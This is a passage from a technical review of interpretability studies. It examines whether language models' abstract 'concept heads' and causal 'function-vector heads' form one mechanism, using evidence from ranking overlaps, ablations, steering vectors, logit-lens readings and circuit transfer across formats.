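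The overlap expected by chance is K²/N if both lists are spread evenly over the whole model, and three times that if both are spread evenly over the same third of the layers. The table applies both assumptions to lists of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in model | Expected, whole model | Expected, same third | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 10 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
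| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 13 | 38 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 2 | 6 | 13 |

The "same third" column is only an illustration. The close match in three models is partly luck, because nothing in the data suggests using a third in particular. Calculating the real figure would require counting how many heads from each list are in each layer, but the paper's layer profiles show average scores. Still, the illustration shows that a modest amount of shared depth could explain the whole excess in Llama 8B. It could not easily explain Qwen 72B, where an overlap of 13 would still have less than a 1-in-100 chance of occurring. The lists in that model would have to be concentrated in fewer layers or related in some other way.

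Pinier and colleagues give actual layer positions for a different task, completing patterns such as AAABAAA. Of the heads they ranked in Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 with the highest concept scores were all in layers 22 to 39 of 80. If the concept and function-vector lists for the seven word relations were both spread evenly over those 18 layers, they would share about nine heads by chance, more than the six observed. Two function-vector heads that cross-format patching repeatedly found are also in this range, in layers 31 and 35.

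In the same study, depth probably explains another overlap. The researchers also identified 130 "repetition heads", which attend mainly to repeated symbols. Nine of these were among the 150 concept heads, about twice the roughly four expected by chance over the whole model. But the repetition heads were in layers 16 to 35, and if each set was spread evenly over its own range of layers, the expected overlap is about 12, slightly more than the nine observed.

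The depth of the removed heads also affects how much an ablation hurts accuracy. Pinier and colleagues found that Llama 70B lost only 8 points of accuracy when they removed the 800 heads that attended most distinctively to the odd symbol out. It lost 15 points when they removed just 130 such heads, chosen to match the layers of the repetition heads as closely as possible. Their main ablations compared each set with random heads from anywhere in the model, and they recommend layer-matched controls for future work.

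### Related scores with different leaders

Two scores can be clearly related across a model's heads even if few heads rank near the top on both. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 heads and two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of 0.4, the two top-10 lists would share about 1 head on average, the top-50 lists about 9 and the top-100 lists about 27. Few people would say that such a model had two unrelated populations of heads. In Llama 8B, the observed overlaps are 1, 12 and 28. Qwen 72B's top-100 overlap also fits a correlation of about 0.4, while Llama 70B's fits about 0.2.

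Induction heads and function-vector heads have a similar relationship. Yin and Steinhardt called them distinct but correlated because the top 2% of heads on each score hardly overlapped, yet each group ranked high on the other's score. A similar percentile comparison would be useful for concept heads. In the 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues report that many heads with high concept scores had low causal effects, but the two measures could still be positively correlated overall.

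Even so, the two rankings do not measure the same thing. Pinier and colleagues estimated causal effects in Llama 70B by full patching and by a faster approximation, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150. By contrast, a list of 20 concept heads and a list of 20 function-vector heads shared at most four heads in any model.

Agreement is lower when the scoring rule changes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranked heads by how far their average output on a task differed from their average on ordinary text, then repeated the ranking without subtracting the ordinary-text average. The two top-ten lists shared only five or six heads. Vectors built from the second list failed completely on naming capitals, because some of its heads had large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task. The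 exact membership of a top ten therefore depends on the scoring rule, though five or six shared heads is still far more than zero or one.

### Which property the researchers select for

The studies of ABA rules found heads that were both causal and abstract, sometimes in the same model in which Opiełka and colleagues found two separate lists. This is partly because the researchers selected heads by causal score before testing them for abstraction. Yang and colleagues applied RSA only to the ten heads of each type with the highest causal scores, and Li and Webb did the same with their three symbol abstraction heads. Both studies also averaged the heads' similarity matrices using the causal scores as weights, so one very influential head could account for most of the result.

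This procedure tests how abstract the causal heads are, but it can't show what share of the abstract heads are causal. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, of which 20 have a substantial causal effect, 200 represent the task abstractly, and 15 do both. A researcher who starts from the causal heads finds that 75% are abstract and concludes that one circuit does both jobs, while a researcher who starts from the abstract heads finds that 7.5% are causal and concludes that the jobs are separate. If none of the 15 shared heads is among the ten most abstract, the second researcher's top ten will contain no causal heads.

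The causal test can also select for some of the abstraction. Yang and colleagues designed their patching so that a head carrying only the literal answer would score zero. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the heads they examined were already selected for carrying something about the rule.

Starting from abstraction has the opposite weakness, because the heads that represent a relation most cleanly may not be the ones that use it most. In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues found that the 100 function-vector heads of Llama 70B represented, to some extent, every task attribute they measured, including the relation. If they had started from those heads and tested only whether the relation was present, they could have reported that causal heads represent concepts.

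However, their conclusion rests on RSA as well as the order of selection. They applied RSA to the causal heads, a test that the studies of ABA rules did not include, and found that the outputs changed with the format.

### Heads that push against the right answer

A head that strongly lowers the probability of the right answer ranks at the bottom by AIE. The heads that Gao and Gao found working against the last label would rank there. Counting only the top-ranked heads as causal leaves such heads out.

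Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B, followed by an unlabelled pair. Under one rule, the label is A if the digits add up to more than 7, so "3,5" is A, "1,2" is B, and the model should label "6,3" as A. One family of tasks, called hierarchical, used comparisons like this, while the other, called modular, used rules about whether the sum was divisible by a number.

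Wang first made a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads per model and task. It contained the 20 to 27 heads with the largest direct contributions to the choice of label, in either direction, plus any others whose contribution reliably depended on the labels in the examples. The next step was a patching test on pairs of prompts that had the same query but different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For pair $i$, changing the rule moves $R$ from $R_i^{\text{clean}}$ to $R_i^{\text{corr}}$, and restoring only head $h$'s direct contribution gives $R_{hi}^{\text{direct}}$. The head's score is its average share of the change:

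$$d_h = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{R_{hi}^{\text{direct}} - R_i^{\text{corr}}}{R_i^{\text{clean}} - R_i^{\text{corr}}}$$

where $I$ contains the pairs in which the rule change moved $R$ by more than 0.5 nats in the expected direction. If a rule change costs 2 nats and restoring one head recovers 0.3, that head's share is 0.15. If restoring it makes matters worse by 0.3, the share is −0.15.

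Wang called a head a writer if its reliable share was at least 0.05, and a canceller if it was −0.05 or below. (The writers in Gao and Gao's account are different, in that they store a sentence's class at its label.) Across the six combinations of model and task, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

Wang then set each group's output to zero on 500 new prompts. The table gives the change in $R$, in nats, and the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers.

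| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
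| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In the top row, removing all 14 heads left the average margin unchanged, so a researcher who ablated them only as one group would conclude that they didn't matter. Yet the two halves of the group each moved the margin by at least a quarter of a nat, in opposite directions. The exact balance depends on the method, since replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero gave −0.17 nats for the whole group. But the halves had opposite effects in all six settings under both kinds of ablation.

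The cancellers do more than add a constant bias towards one label. In each setting, Wang took the canceller with the most negative direct contribution and shuffled the information it read from each position, leaving its attention unchanged. This removed between 52% and 83% of its negative contribution, so most of the suppression depended on what the prompt contained.

A canceller on one task can be a helper on another. In the 410M model, removing the hierarchical task's cancellers lowered the right antonym's score by 1.56 nats, so as a group these heads help with antonyms. On country–capital prompts, the same group still worked against the right answer. Averaging over tasks, as the AIE does, can therefore give a score near zero to a head that has a substantial effect on every task.

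Ignoring the sign of the ablation effects doesn't solve the problem. When Wang ranked heads by absolute effect size, the top-20 lists included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers on the hierarchical task, and 16 of 27 writers but only 1 of 13 cancellers on the modular task.

These results are limited evidence about concept heads. The models were small and could barely do the tasks, with accuracies between 55% and 61% on a choice between two labels, so the cancellers may partly reflect a computation the models had not learned well. Wang also chose the heads without using AIE, and notes that their overlap with standard function-vector heads is untested. The study also did not measure whether cancellers represent the rule abstractly.

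In the four larger models, Opiełka and colleagues found that AIE scores peak at zero and have a long tail only on the positive side. This doesn't establish that strong cancellers are rare in those models, because AIE measures changes in probability, which hides suppression. If a scrambled prompt gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, a helpful head can raise it by up to 0.95, while a harmful one can lower it by at most 0.05. Ranking concept heads by their signed effect on log-probability would be a fairer check.

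### Effects too small to rank

Heads can also matter a great deal as a group without any one standing out, as the readers do in Gao and Gao's account. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that intervening on one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. It notes that redundancy is common in neural networks, since researchers can often prune a trained model without losing much performance. Patching into scrambled prompts has a related weakness, since each head may supply only a small part of what the answer needs.

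Suppose "dirty" has a probability of 2% on a scrambled prompt. Patching any one of ten concept heads adds 0.5 to its log-odds, patching one function-vector head adds 2, and these effects add up when heads are patched together. The function-vector head alone raises the probability to 13%, while a single concept head raises it to about 3.3%, so each of the ten would rank far below the function-vector head. But patching all ten together raises the probability to 75%, a gain of 73 percentage points, although their individual gains add up to only about 13.

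There is some evidence against this picture. Adding a concept vector to a bare query tests several heads at once, and in Llama 70B it gave 2% accuracy. But that vector contained only three heads, and in Gao and Gao's models it took about twenty readers to account for most of an effect. A proper test would patch the top 20, 50 and 100 concept heads as groups, alongside layer-matched groups of other heads.

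### One score for seven relations

Both rankings also favour heads that respond to many relations. A head that writes a fixed vector for antonyms and treats every other relation alike has a concept score of only about 0.23, as an earlier calculation showed. If patching that head raises the right answer's probability by 0.14 on antonym prompts and has no effect on the other six relations, its AIE, averaged over all seven, is only 0.02. Both lists could therefore miss a head that represents antonyms and makes the model produce them but does nothing else, which is the kind of head the single-circuit hypothesis predicts.

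The concept half of this problem is easy to fix. To score heads for antonyms alone, a researcher would mark each pair of prompts 1 if both are antonym prompts and 0 if only one is, and leave out pairs with neither. The specialist's score would then rise from 0.23 to 1. The researcher would also compute AIE on antonym prompts alone, compare the top ten heads on each measure, and repeat this for each relation. In a model with 5,120 heads, the seven comparisons together would produce only about 0.14 shared heads by chance on average, so even two or three would be notable.

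It is uncertain whether many such specialists exist. Todd and colleagues found that largely the same heads drive different tasks, which suggests that most of the important causal heads are generalists. But in verbal analogies, Yang and colleagues found that the heads that mattered for antonyms and synonyms were partly different, which suggests some specialization.

### The claim that survives

In all four models, the heads with the highest AIE are not the heads with the highest concept scores, contrary to the strongest form of the single-circuit hypothesis. The gap is too large to be explained by measurement noise. Among generalist heads with positive individual effects, the top-ranked heads by AIE are different from the top-ranked heads by concept score.

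The evidence does not support two unrelated populations of heads. The longer lists overlap more than unrelated lists would, but it is unclear how much of the overlap arises only because the heads sit at similar depths, since no one has compared the lists layer by layer.

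## Is it the same task when the format changes?

Opiełka and colleagues treat open-ended and multiple-choice antonym questions as the same task, and they count a head as abstract only if its output stays similar across both formats. How much their dissociation shows depends on whether changing the format really leaves the task the same.

### One relation, two kinds of answer

The argument for treating both formats as one task is that the relation is the same. "Dirty" is the opposite of "clean" however the question is asked, and a person who knows this can answer in either format. The single-circuit hypothesis is also a claim about format-invariant representations, so changing the format is the obvious way to test it. Opiełka and colleagues describe a new format or language as out of distribution for a function vector, which implies that the task has not changed.

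The argument against starts from what the model has to write. Let ant(x) be the antonym of x, and let $o_A$ to $o_D$ be the four options. The two formats then ask for different things:

- open-ended: given x, write ant(x)
- multiple-choice: given x and $o_A, \dots, o_D$, write the letter k for which $o_k$ = ant(x)

A signal that made the model write "dirty" would produce the right answer to the open-ended question but the wrong one to the multiple-choice question, where the answer is a letter. A useful causal signal should therefore differ between the formats. Activation patching at the last position selects for signals useful there, so it will tend to pick out heads whose output depends on the format.

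The function vectors still clustered by format when the letters were removed and both formats called for a word. This doesn't resolve the objection, because recalling "dirty" and selecting it from a list may require different signals.

The single-circuit hypothesis could be true even if the causal signal differs between formats, as long as part of the signal identifies the relation in every format and later layers rely mainly on that part. The signal could also carry format-specific instructions, and cosine similarity could easily fail to reveal the shared part. The objection therefore counts only against the stronger claim that the whole signal is identical in every format.

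### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a head writes (1, 0) after open-ended antonym examples and (0, 1) after multiple-choice ones. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0, but a later component that adds the two entries would get 1 from either vector and respond identically to both. Even vectors that point in nearly opposite directions can have the same effect. For example, (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but the entries of each sum to 1.

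More generally, a component that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot v$ cannot distinguish two vectors $u$ and $v$ if

$$w \cdot (u - v) = 0$$

In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, two vectors can differ in a great many ways and still satisfy this condition.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in real models. It compares two steering vectors for each of several traits, one made from the average difference between contrasting prompts and the other from the main axis along which the activations varied. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on behaviour always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This demonstrates interchangeability only where both vectors noticeably changed behaviour, since two vectors that do nothing would also have matching effects.

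*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that very similar representations always supported similar performance, but similar performance was also common when the representations were quite different. Its explanation is that performance depends only on information relevant to the task, while measures of representational similarity also count irrelevant information. For a component that needs only the relation, the question format would be irrelevant information.

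This may explain why function-vector heads still had the largest effects when Opiełka and colleagues patched them across formats. Their outputs were nearly orthogonal, but later layers may respond to something the outputs share. Still, the vectors aren't fully interchangeable, because the multiple-choice function vector also made the model open a bracket where it should have written a word.

The toy example is consistent with both results. A component that subtracts the second entry from the first outputs 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). The sum could then indicate the relation and the difference the format. A head like this would carry the relation in every format and still get a low concept score.

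A researcher could look for a shared part by training a classifier to tell antonyms from plurals using the heads' outputs on open-ended prompts, then testing it on multiple-choice prompts. High accuracy would show that the outputs in the two formats share a representation of the relation, even if their cosine similarity is low.

### Rewording the prompt

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a vector from one wording of a task works with another. The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals, translation into Spanish, and finding a word's first letter. Each task had eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =", "What is the antonym of X?" and "Antonym relation: X maps to".

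Each of the eight templates can supply a vector for the other seven, which gives 56 directed pairs per task. Across 12 tasks and six models, that makes 4,032 pairs. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

Nadaf did not select any heads. The vector for a task, template and layer is the difference between two averages of the whole residual stream at the last position:

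$$v_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell \mid \text{with examples}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h_\ell \mid \text{without examples}\big)$$

Both averages cover the same 15 inputs, with five examples before each input in the first and none in the second. Nadaf then added the vector to prompts without examples, tried many layers and strengths, and reported the best result. The table gives accuracy for six of the tasks in the base Llama model.

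| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Capitals | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Object colours | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |

The average loss was small, between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points depending on the model. Moving to a template in a different style reduced accuracy no more than moving to another in the same style. When transfer failed, it was usually because the vector was weak to begin with. In the base Llama model, for instance, the antonym vector from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached only 10% accuracy on its own template, compared with 92% for "Given the word X, the antonym is".

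The cosine similarity between two templates' function vectors hardly helped to predict whether transfer between them would work. The task alone explained between 40% and 59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Low cosine similarity between function vectors is therefore weak evidence that they do different things.

These results are limited evidence about format-invariance, because the eight templates vary how the prompt describes the task but not what the model has to produce. The right answer is the same word in all eight, and none of them is multiple-choice.

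Every template also names the task. A prompt such as "antonym(clean) =" already identifies the relation, so the vector may only push the model to give a short answer straight away. The results for capitals fit this explanation. The base Llama model got 8% right on bare prompts and 84% after five examples, so it evidently knew most of the capitals but needed help giving them. Adding the plurals vector to an antonym prompt would test this. If accuracy rose almost as much as with the antonym vector, the vectors would carry little information about the relation.

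### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf had expected steering to fail where the model's activations contained no sign of the right answer. To look for such signs, the study used the logit lens, a method that shows what a model would predict if its processing stopped at an intermediate layer. The researcher takes the residual stream after layer ℓ and applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$:

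$$\text{logits}_\ell = \operatorname{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

The tokens with the highest logits are the lens's reading of that layer. The lens isn't trained, so it can't have learned the task itself, as a probe might.

Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without examples or steering. A reading counted as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the top ten, and the lens succeeded on a task if it was correct on more than 10% of prompts at its best layer. Steering had to pass the same 10% threshold. Each of the 12 tasks in each of the six models falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the lens succeeded and whether steering did.

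| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The abstract calls steering without decodability "universal", but only 10 of the 72 cases show this pattern, while both steering and decoding worked in 58. None of the ten comes from the base versions of Gemma and Mistral. One of them, naming a word's category in the base Llama model, is doubtful because its mean steering accuracy was 8.5%, below the threshold. It appears to have qualified because one template reached 40%.

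Nadaf uses "universal" for a different claim, that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task in every model. But by the study's own figures, the lens was more accurate in 12 of the 72 cases. Six of these involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, for which the lens had an easier test, but the other six are ordinary comparisons. The abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* on the ICML website drops "universal" and says that steering "routinely" succeeds where the lens fails.

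Individual gaps can still be large. On capitals, the base Llama model reached 88% accuracy with the best template's vector, while the lens decoded the answer on at most 5.6% of prompts. Nadaf tried two stronger decoders on cases like this. One rescaled and shifted each layer's activations before applying the lens, and closed only 1 of 14 gaps on a slightly longer list of cases. The other, a small neural network trained to predict the answer, closed 5 of 10.

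To check that the network wasn't just learning which answers were common, Nadaf trained a copy on shuffled answers and required the real one to do better. Three of the five cases that remained are weak evidence because they involve object colours. There are only about eight possible colours, so a decoder can get nearly every answer into its top ten by listing every colour. The shuffled copies scored between 88% and 99%, which left almost no room for the real network to do better.

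The comparison between steering and the lens is also uneven. Nadaf read the lens on unsteered prompts. On capitals, the base Llama model got most of these prompts wrong, so it makes sense that the lens didn't find the correct answer.

Reading the lens after steering is a fairer test. In the same model and task, the right answer's first token appeared in the top ten on at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer. But the lens at the last layer shows the model's next-token prediction, so if that layer was included, the steered model must usually have produced some other token before the answer. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens but used the lens to check only the first, so part of the gap between the steering and lens results probably comes from the scoring.

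Even a perfect logit lens result would be only indirect evidence about the single-circuit hypothesis, because the lens detects the answer, such as "Paris", rather than the task of naming capitals. Nadaf argues that function vectors encode instructions for a computation. If so, the answer should be missing from the layers where the vector acts, even though the model could represent the task very clearly there. RSA and task classifiers measure the task representation itself, so a logit lens failure can't be treated as a low concept score.

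### Replacing the examples' activations

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for the task in the activations of Llama 3.2 3B and found it in places where changing it had no effect. Each prompt contained five examples of one of eight tasks, including writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number and giving an antonym. From layer 4 onward, a simple classifier could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the activations at the last token of the final example.

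They then averaged the activations at that token over ten prompts for one task and wrote the average into prompts for another. They counted a transfer if the model gave the source task's answer. The transfer rate was 0% at all 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero at layer 14 didn't reduce accuracy, so accuracy evidently didn't depend on the information at that position.

Replacing many positions at once worked much better, at least for some tasks. Replacing all the tokens of all five examples at layer 8 made the model produce the word in capitals on 96% of prompts that asked it to repeat a word. Replacing only the examples' outputs gave 94% transfer, while replacing only the inputs gave 0%. In a related test, replacing all of the about 19 output tokens gave 90% transfer, but replacing ten of them gave only 10%.

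The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but their full results for replacing every example token average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. One of these, from capitals to doubling, scored 100%, but a number has no capital form, so the model could have got this score by copying the number. No transfer to or from the antonym task exceeded 30%.

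The single-position result seems to conflict with Hendel, Geva and Globerson's finding that a vector at one position can carry a whole task, but the two studies used different positions. Cheng and Zhang tested the end of the last example, the separator after it and the first token of the query. They did not test the last token of the prompt, where Hendel and colleagues inserted their vectors and where the model makes its prediction. Attention heads may have already gathered what the examples have in common at that token. If a vector is replaced at an earlier position, the model can still get the task from the other examples.

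Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures information spread over many positions. But they also averaged their own single-position activations over ten prompts and still got no transfer, so the choice of position is a simpler explanation.

#### The missing full stop

Cheng and Zhang also tested format by pairing tasks that differ only in how the answer looks. Patching from a task with answers like "CAT" into one with answers like "CAT." gave 0% transfer, and so did patching from "5" to "five" in the letter-counting task. They conclude that the model encodes templates for the output, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", rather than an abstract task.

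The full-stop result doesn't support this conclusion very well. Both tasks require capitals, so the only possible sign of a transfer is that the full stop disappears. If the activations contained only the abstract instruction "write it in capitals", replacing them with activations from the other task would change nothing. The model would still write "CAT.", and the transfer rate would be 0%. We would therefore expect the same result whether the representation is abstract or the templates are incompatible.

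The failure may also have a mechanical cause, because the researchers copied activations position by position and a full stop adds a token to every example's output. In another of their tests, patching from "repeat the word" gave 100% transfer when the receiving task repeated a word twice and 0% when it repeated a word three or four times.

The successful transfers are more informative about format. Patching from "cat cat" into "cat, cat" gave 90% transfer, so the patch usually removed the comma. In a sentiment task, patching from prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative" into prompts with "good" and "bad" gave 100%, so by the study's definition of transfer, the model must have switched to the source prompt's labels. The patched activations therefore carried specific details of the output, as expected if the examples' tokens are still recognisable at layer 8. They may also have carried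 an abstract task, but patching between two versions of the same task can't show whether they did.

### Instructions in place of examples

Davidson and colleagues compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give written instructions. The right continuation for Egypt is "Cairo" whether the prompt lists country–capital pairs or asks for a capital, so the objection that different answers need different signals doesn't apply. Yet using patching, they found mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt.

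Unrelated lists of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the four to seven shared heads show that the mechanisms overlap. But the heads that matter most depend on how the prompt presents the task, even when the required output doesn't change. This makes it less likely that the format effects in Opiełka and colleagues' study come only from the difference between words and letters.

Part of the difference between the lists could come from the patching itself. In prompts with examples, Davidson and colleagues scrambled the answers, which leaves the layout intact. An instruction can't be scrambled in the same way, so they replaced it with unrelated text, a random but equally probable sequence of tokens, or an instruction for another task. Only the last still indicates that there is a task to do. Patching into the other two could therefore also pick out heads that signal that there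 is a task without specifying which one.

The researchers also built vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and average activations from the other. These mixed vectors gave lower accuracy than matched ones, but the drop was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the activations from examples. Heads that matter for instructions apparently play a minor part in learning from examples, while heads that matter for examples seem to play less of a part in following instructions. For instructions, causal effects were also weaker and spread across more heads, so the top 20 heads capture less of the mechanism.

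Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation. They compared heads that affect the answer, and a model could recognise "capitals" in the same way from both prompts using heads that appear on neither list, most obviously concept heads.

### Several mechanisms within one task

A task may not have a single mechanism even when the format changes very little. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks common in circuit research: addition, completing a repeated sequence, working out who received an object, and recalling which object is in which box. None of these tasks involves learning a word relation from examples. The researchers wrote 32 variants that kept the underlying relation but changed the wording (as in active and passive versions of a sentence), the number of items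 or the subject matter.

For each variant, they looked for the connections that contributed most to the right answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then measured its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit is disabled:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit alone and −1 with every component disabled, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

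Rai and colleagues tested each circuit on other variants of its task, using 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. That makes 172 successes in 272 transfers, so the typical result is partial sharing. Some failures were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. But for repeated sequences, every transfer succeeded.

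The study also shows how a search over mixed prompts can hide such differences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition failed completely on the box task (−0.17), and the circuit for the box task did little for addition (0.12). But a search on an equal mixture of the two found one circuit that worked for both, with faithfulness scores of 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for boxes. Almost all of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

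The same could happen when Opiełka and colleagues average causal effects over three formats. Their list of function-vector heads might mix heads that handle different formats. The heads' summed output would then vary with the format even if each head did only one thing. The best evidence against this explanation is that three heads ranked in the top ten for every format, and their outputs also changed with the format.

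Researchers could measure the overlap directly by finding one circuit for open-ended antonyms and another for multiple-choice antonyms, then testing each on the other format. This would also help show how the model answers multiple-choice questions. If it computes the antonym and then matches it to an option, the two circuits should share the connections that produce the antonym. If it selects the option most closely related to the word in the question, they may share very little.

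## Does the abstract representation do any causal work?

Steering with a concept vector can make a model produce an antonym, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the vector when given an ordinary antonym prompt.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there. They call it inert if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it. An inert representation could be a backup, in which case removing it could affect the answer only when the usual mechanism fails. It could also be a by-product of some other computation, in which case removing it would never affect the answer.

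| The representation is | Removed from an intact model | Removed after disabling the usual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls further if the representation has its own route to the answer |
| A backup | Little change | Accuracy falls further |
| A by-product | Little change | Little change |

In practice, researchers usually remove heads, which is a cruder intervention. A head can do several jobs, and removing it stops all of them.

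### Removing concept heads from 17 models

Pinier and colleagues removed concept heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw seven words in an abstract pattern and had to supply the eighth. For example, "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" has the pattern AAABAAA, so the eighth word should be "risk". There were eight patterns, and each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern in different words.

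The researchers ranked every head by its patching effect and by its concept score. They computed the concept score over prompts with English words, German words or symbols, in open-ended and multiple-choice versions. They also ranked heads by similarity to human brain activity, using EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from people solving the same kind of puzzle. A head scored highly on this measure if patterns that produced similar outputs in the head also produced similar signals at the front of the scalp.

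They then worked down each ranking, setting more and more heads to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from setting the same number of randomly chosen heads to zero. The table shows where the average gap across the 17 models was widest.

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
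| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

With all heads intact, the models' accuracy averaged about 63%. Over the first 30% of heads removed, going in order of patching effect or concept score lowered accuracy more than random removal in every model, and going in order of similarity to EEG did so in 15 of the 17. A head's similarity to EEG had almost no relation to its patching effect (mean rank correlation 0.02) and only a weak and inconsistent one to its concept score.

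The function-vector heads' lead is impressive because Pinier and colleagues found these heads using only open-ended prompts but measured the damage on multiple-choice ones, while the concept ranking drew on both formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the top 125 function-vector heads, or 2.4% of the model's heads, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the score expected from choosing among the four options at random. Removing 800 cut it to zero, probably because the model had stopped choosing from the options and so had lost more than the ability to follow the pattern.

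### What else a fifth of the heads includes

In the table, concept heads appear to matter, but less than function-vector heads. The 20.7 points are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because 19.5% of the heads in Llama 70B is about 1,000 heads, and a list that long will include many function-vector heads.

Some overlap between the concept heads and the function-vector heads doesn't affect the comparison, because a random list of 1,000 heads would also include about 19.5% of the function-vector heads. The comparison is misleading only if the concept list includes a larger share, which it probably does if both kinds of head are concentrated in the middle layers. Suppose the 1,000 concept heads and the 125 most important function-vector heads are spread evenly over the same third of the layers, which contains about 1,700 heads. The concept list would then include about 73 of the 125, compared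 with 24 on a random list. Removing all 125 is enough to push the model below chance, so removing an extra 49 could account for much of the damage.

Pinier and colleagues don't report how many heads the two lists share. They also didn't repeat the removal with the shared heads left in place or match the random controls for depth. They computed concept scores at the last position in the prompt but zeroed the heads at every position, so some of the damage could come from disrupting unrelated work that these heads do earlier in the prompt.

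A fairer test would remove the top 20 or 50 concept heads, except any that also rank high for patching effect, and compare the loss with the loss from removing random heads in the same layers.

### Repetition heads and depth

Pinier and colleagues did use layer-matched controls in a smaller experiment on repetition heads, which favour repeated symbols. These heads tend to have high concept scores (rank correlation 0.45), so the researchers wondered whether they build the representation that concept heads carry. They removed 130 repetition heads from Llama 70B and recorded the outputs of concept heads in later layers.

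For comparison, they removed 130 novelty heads, which attend to the odd symbol out, and five random sets of 25 heads that were neither repetition nor novelty heads. They matched both controls to the repetition heads' layers as closely as possible. The last column shows the change in a correlation, initially 0.401, that measures how similarly the later concept heads arranged the same items in the two question formats.

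| Heads removed | Loss of accuracy | Change in similarity across formats |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | 5.5 points | +0.026 |
| 130 novelty heads | 15 points | −0.060 |
| 25 random heads (mean of five sets) | 3.8 points | −0.017 |

Removing the repetition heads didn't damage the concept heads' representation by this measure. A classifier trained on the intact model could also still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs on every trial. This adds little evidence, because the classifier was 100% accurate in the other conditions too, including the one where the model's accuracy fell by 15 points. That drop does show that having the pattern available isn't enough to produce the right answer.

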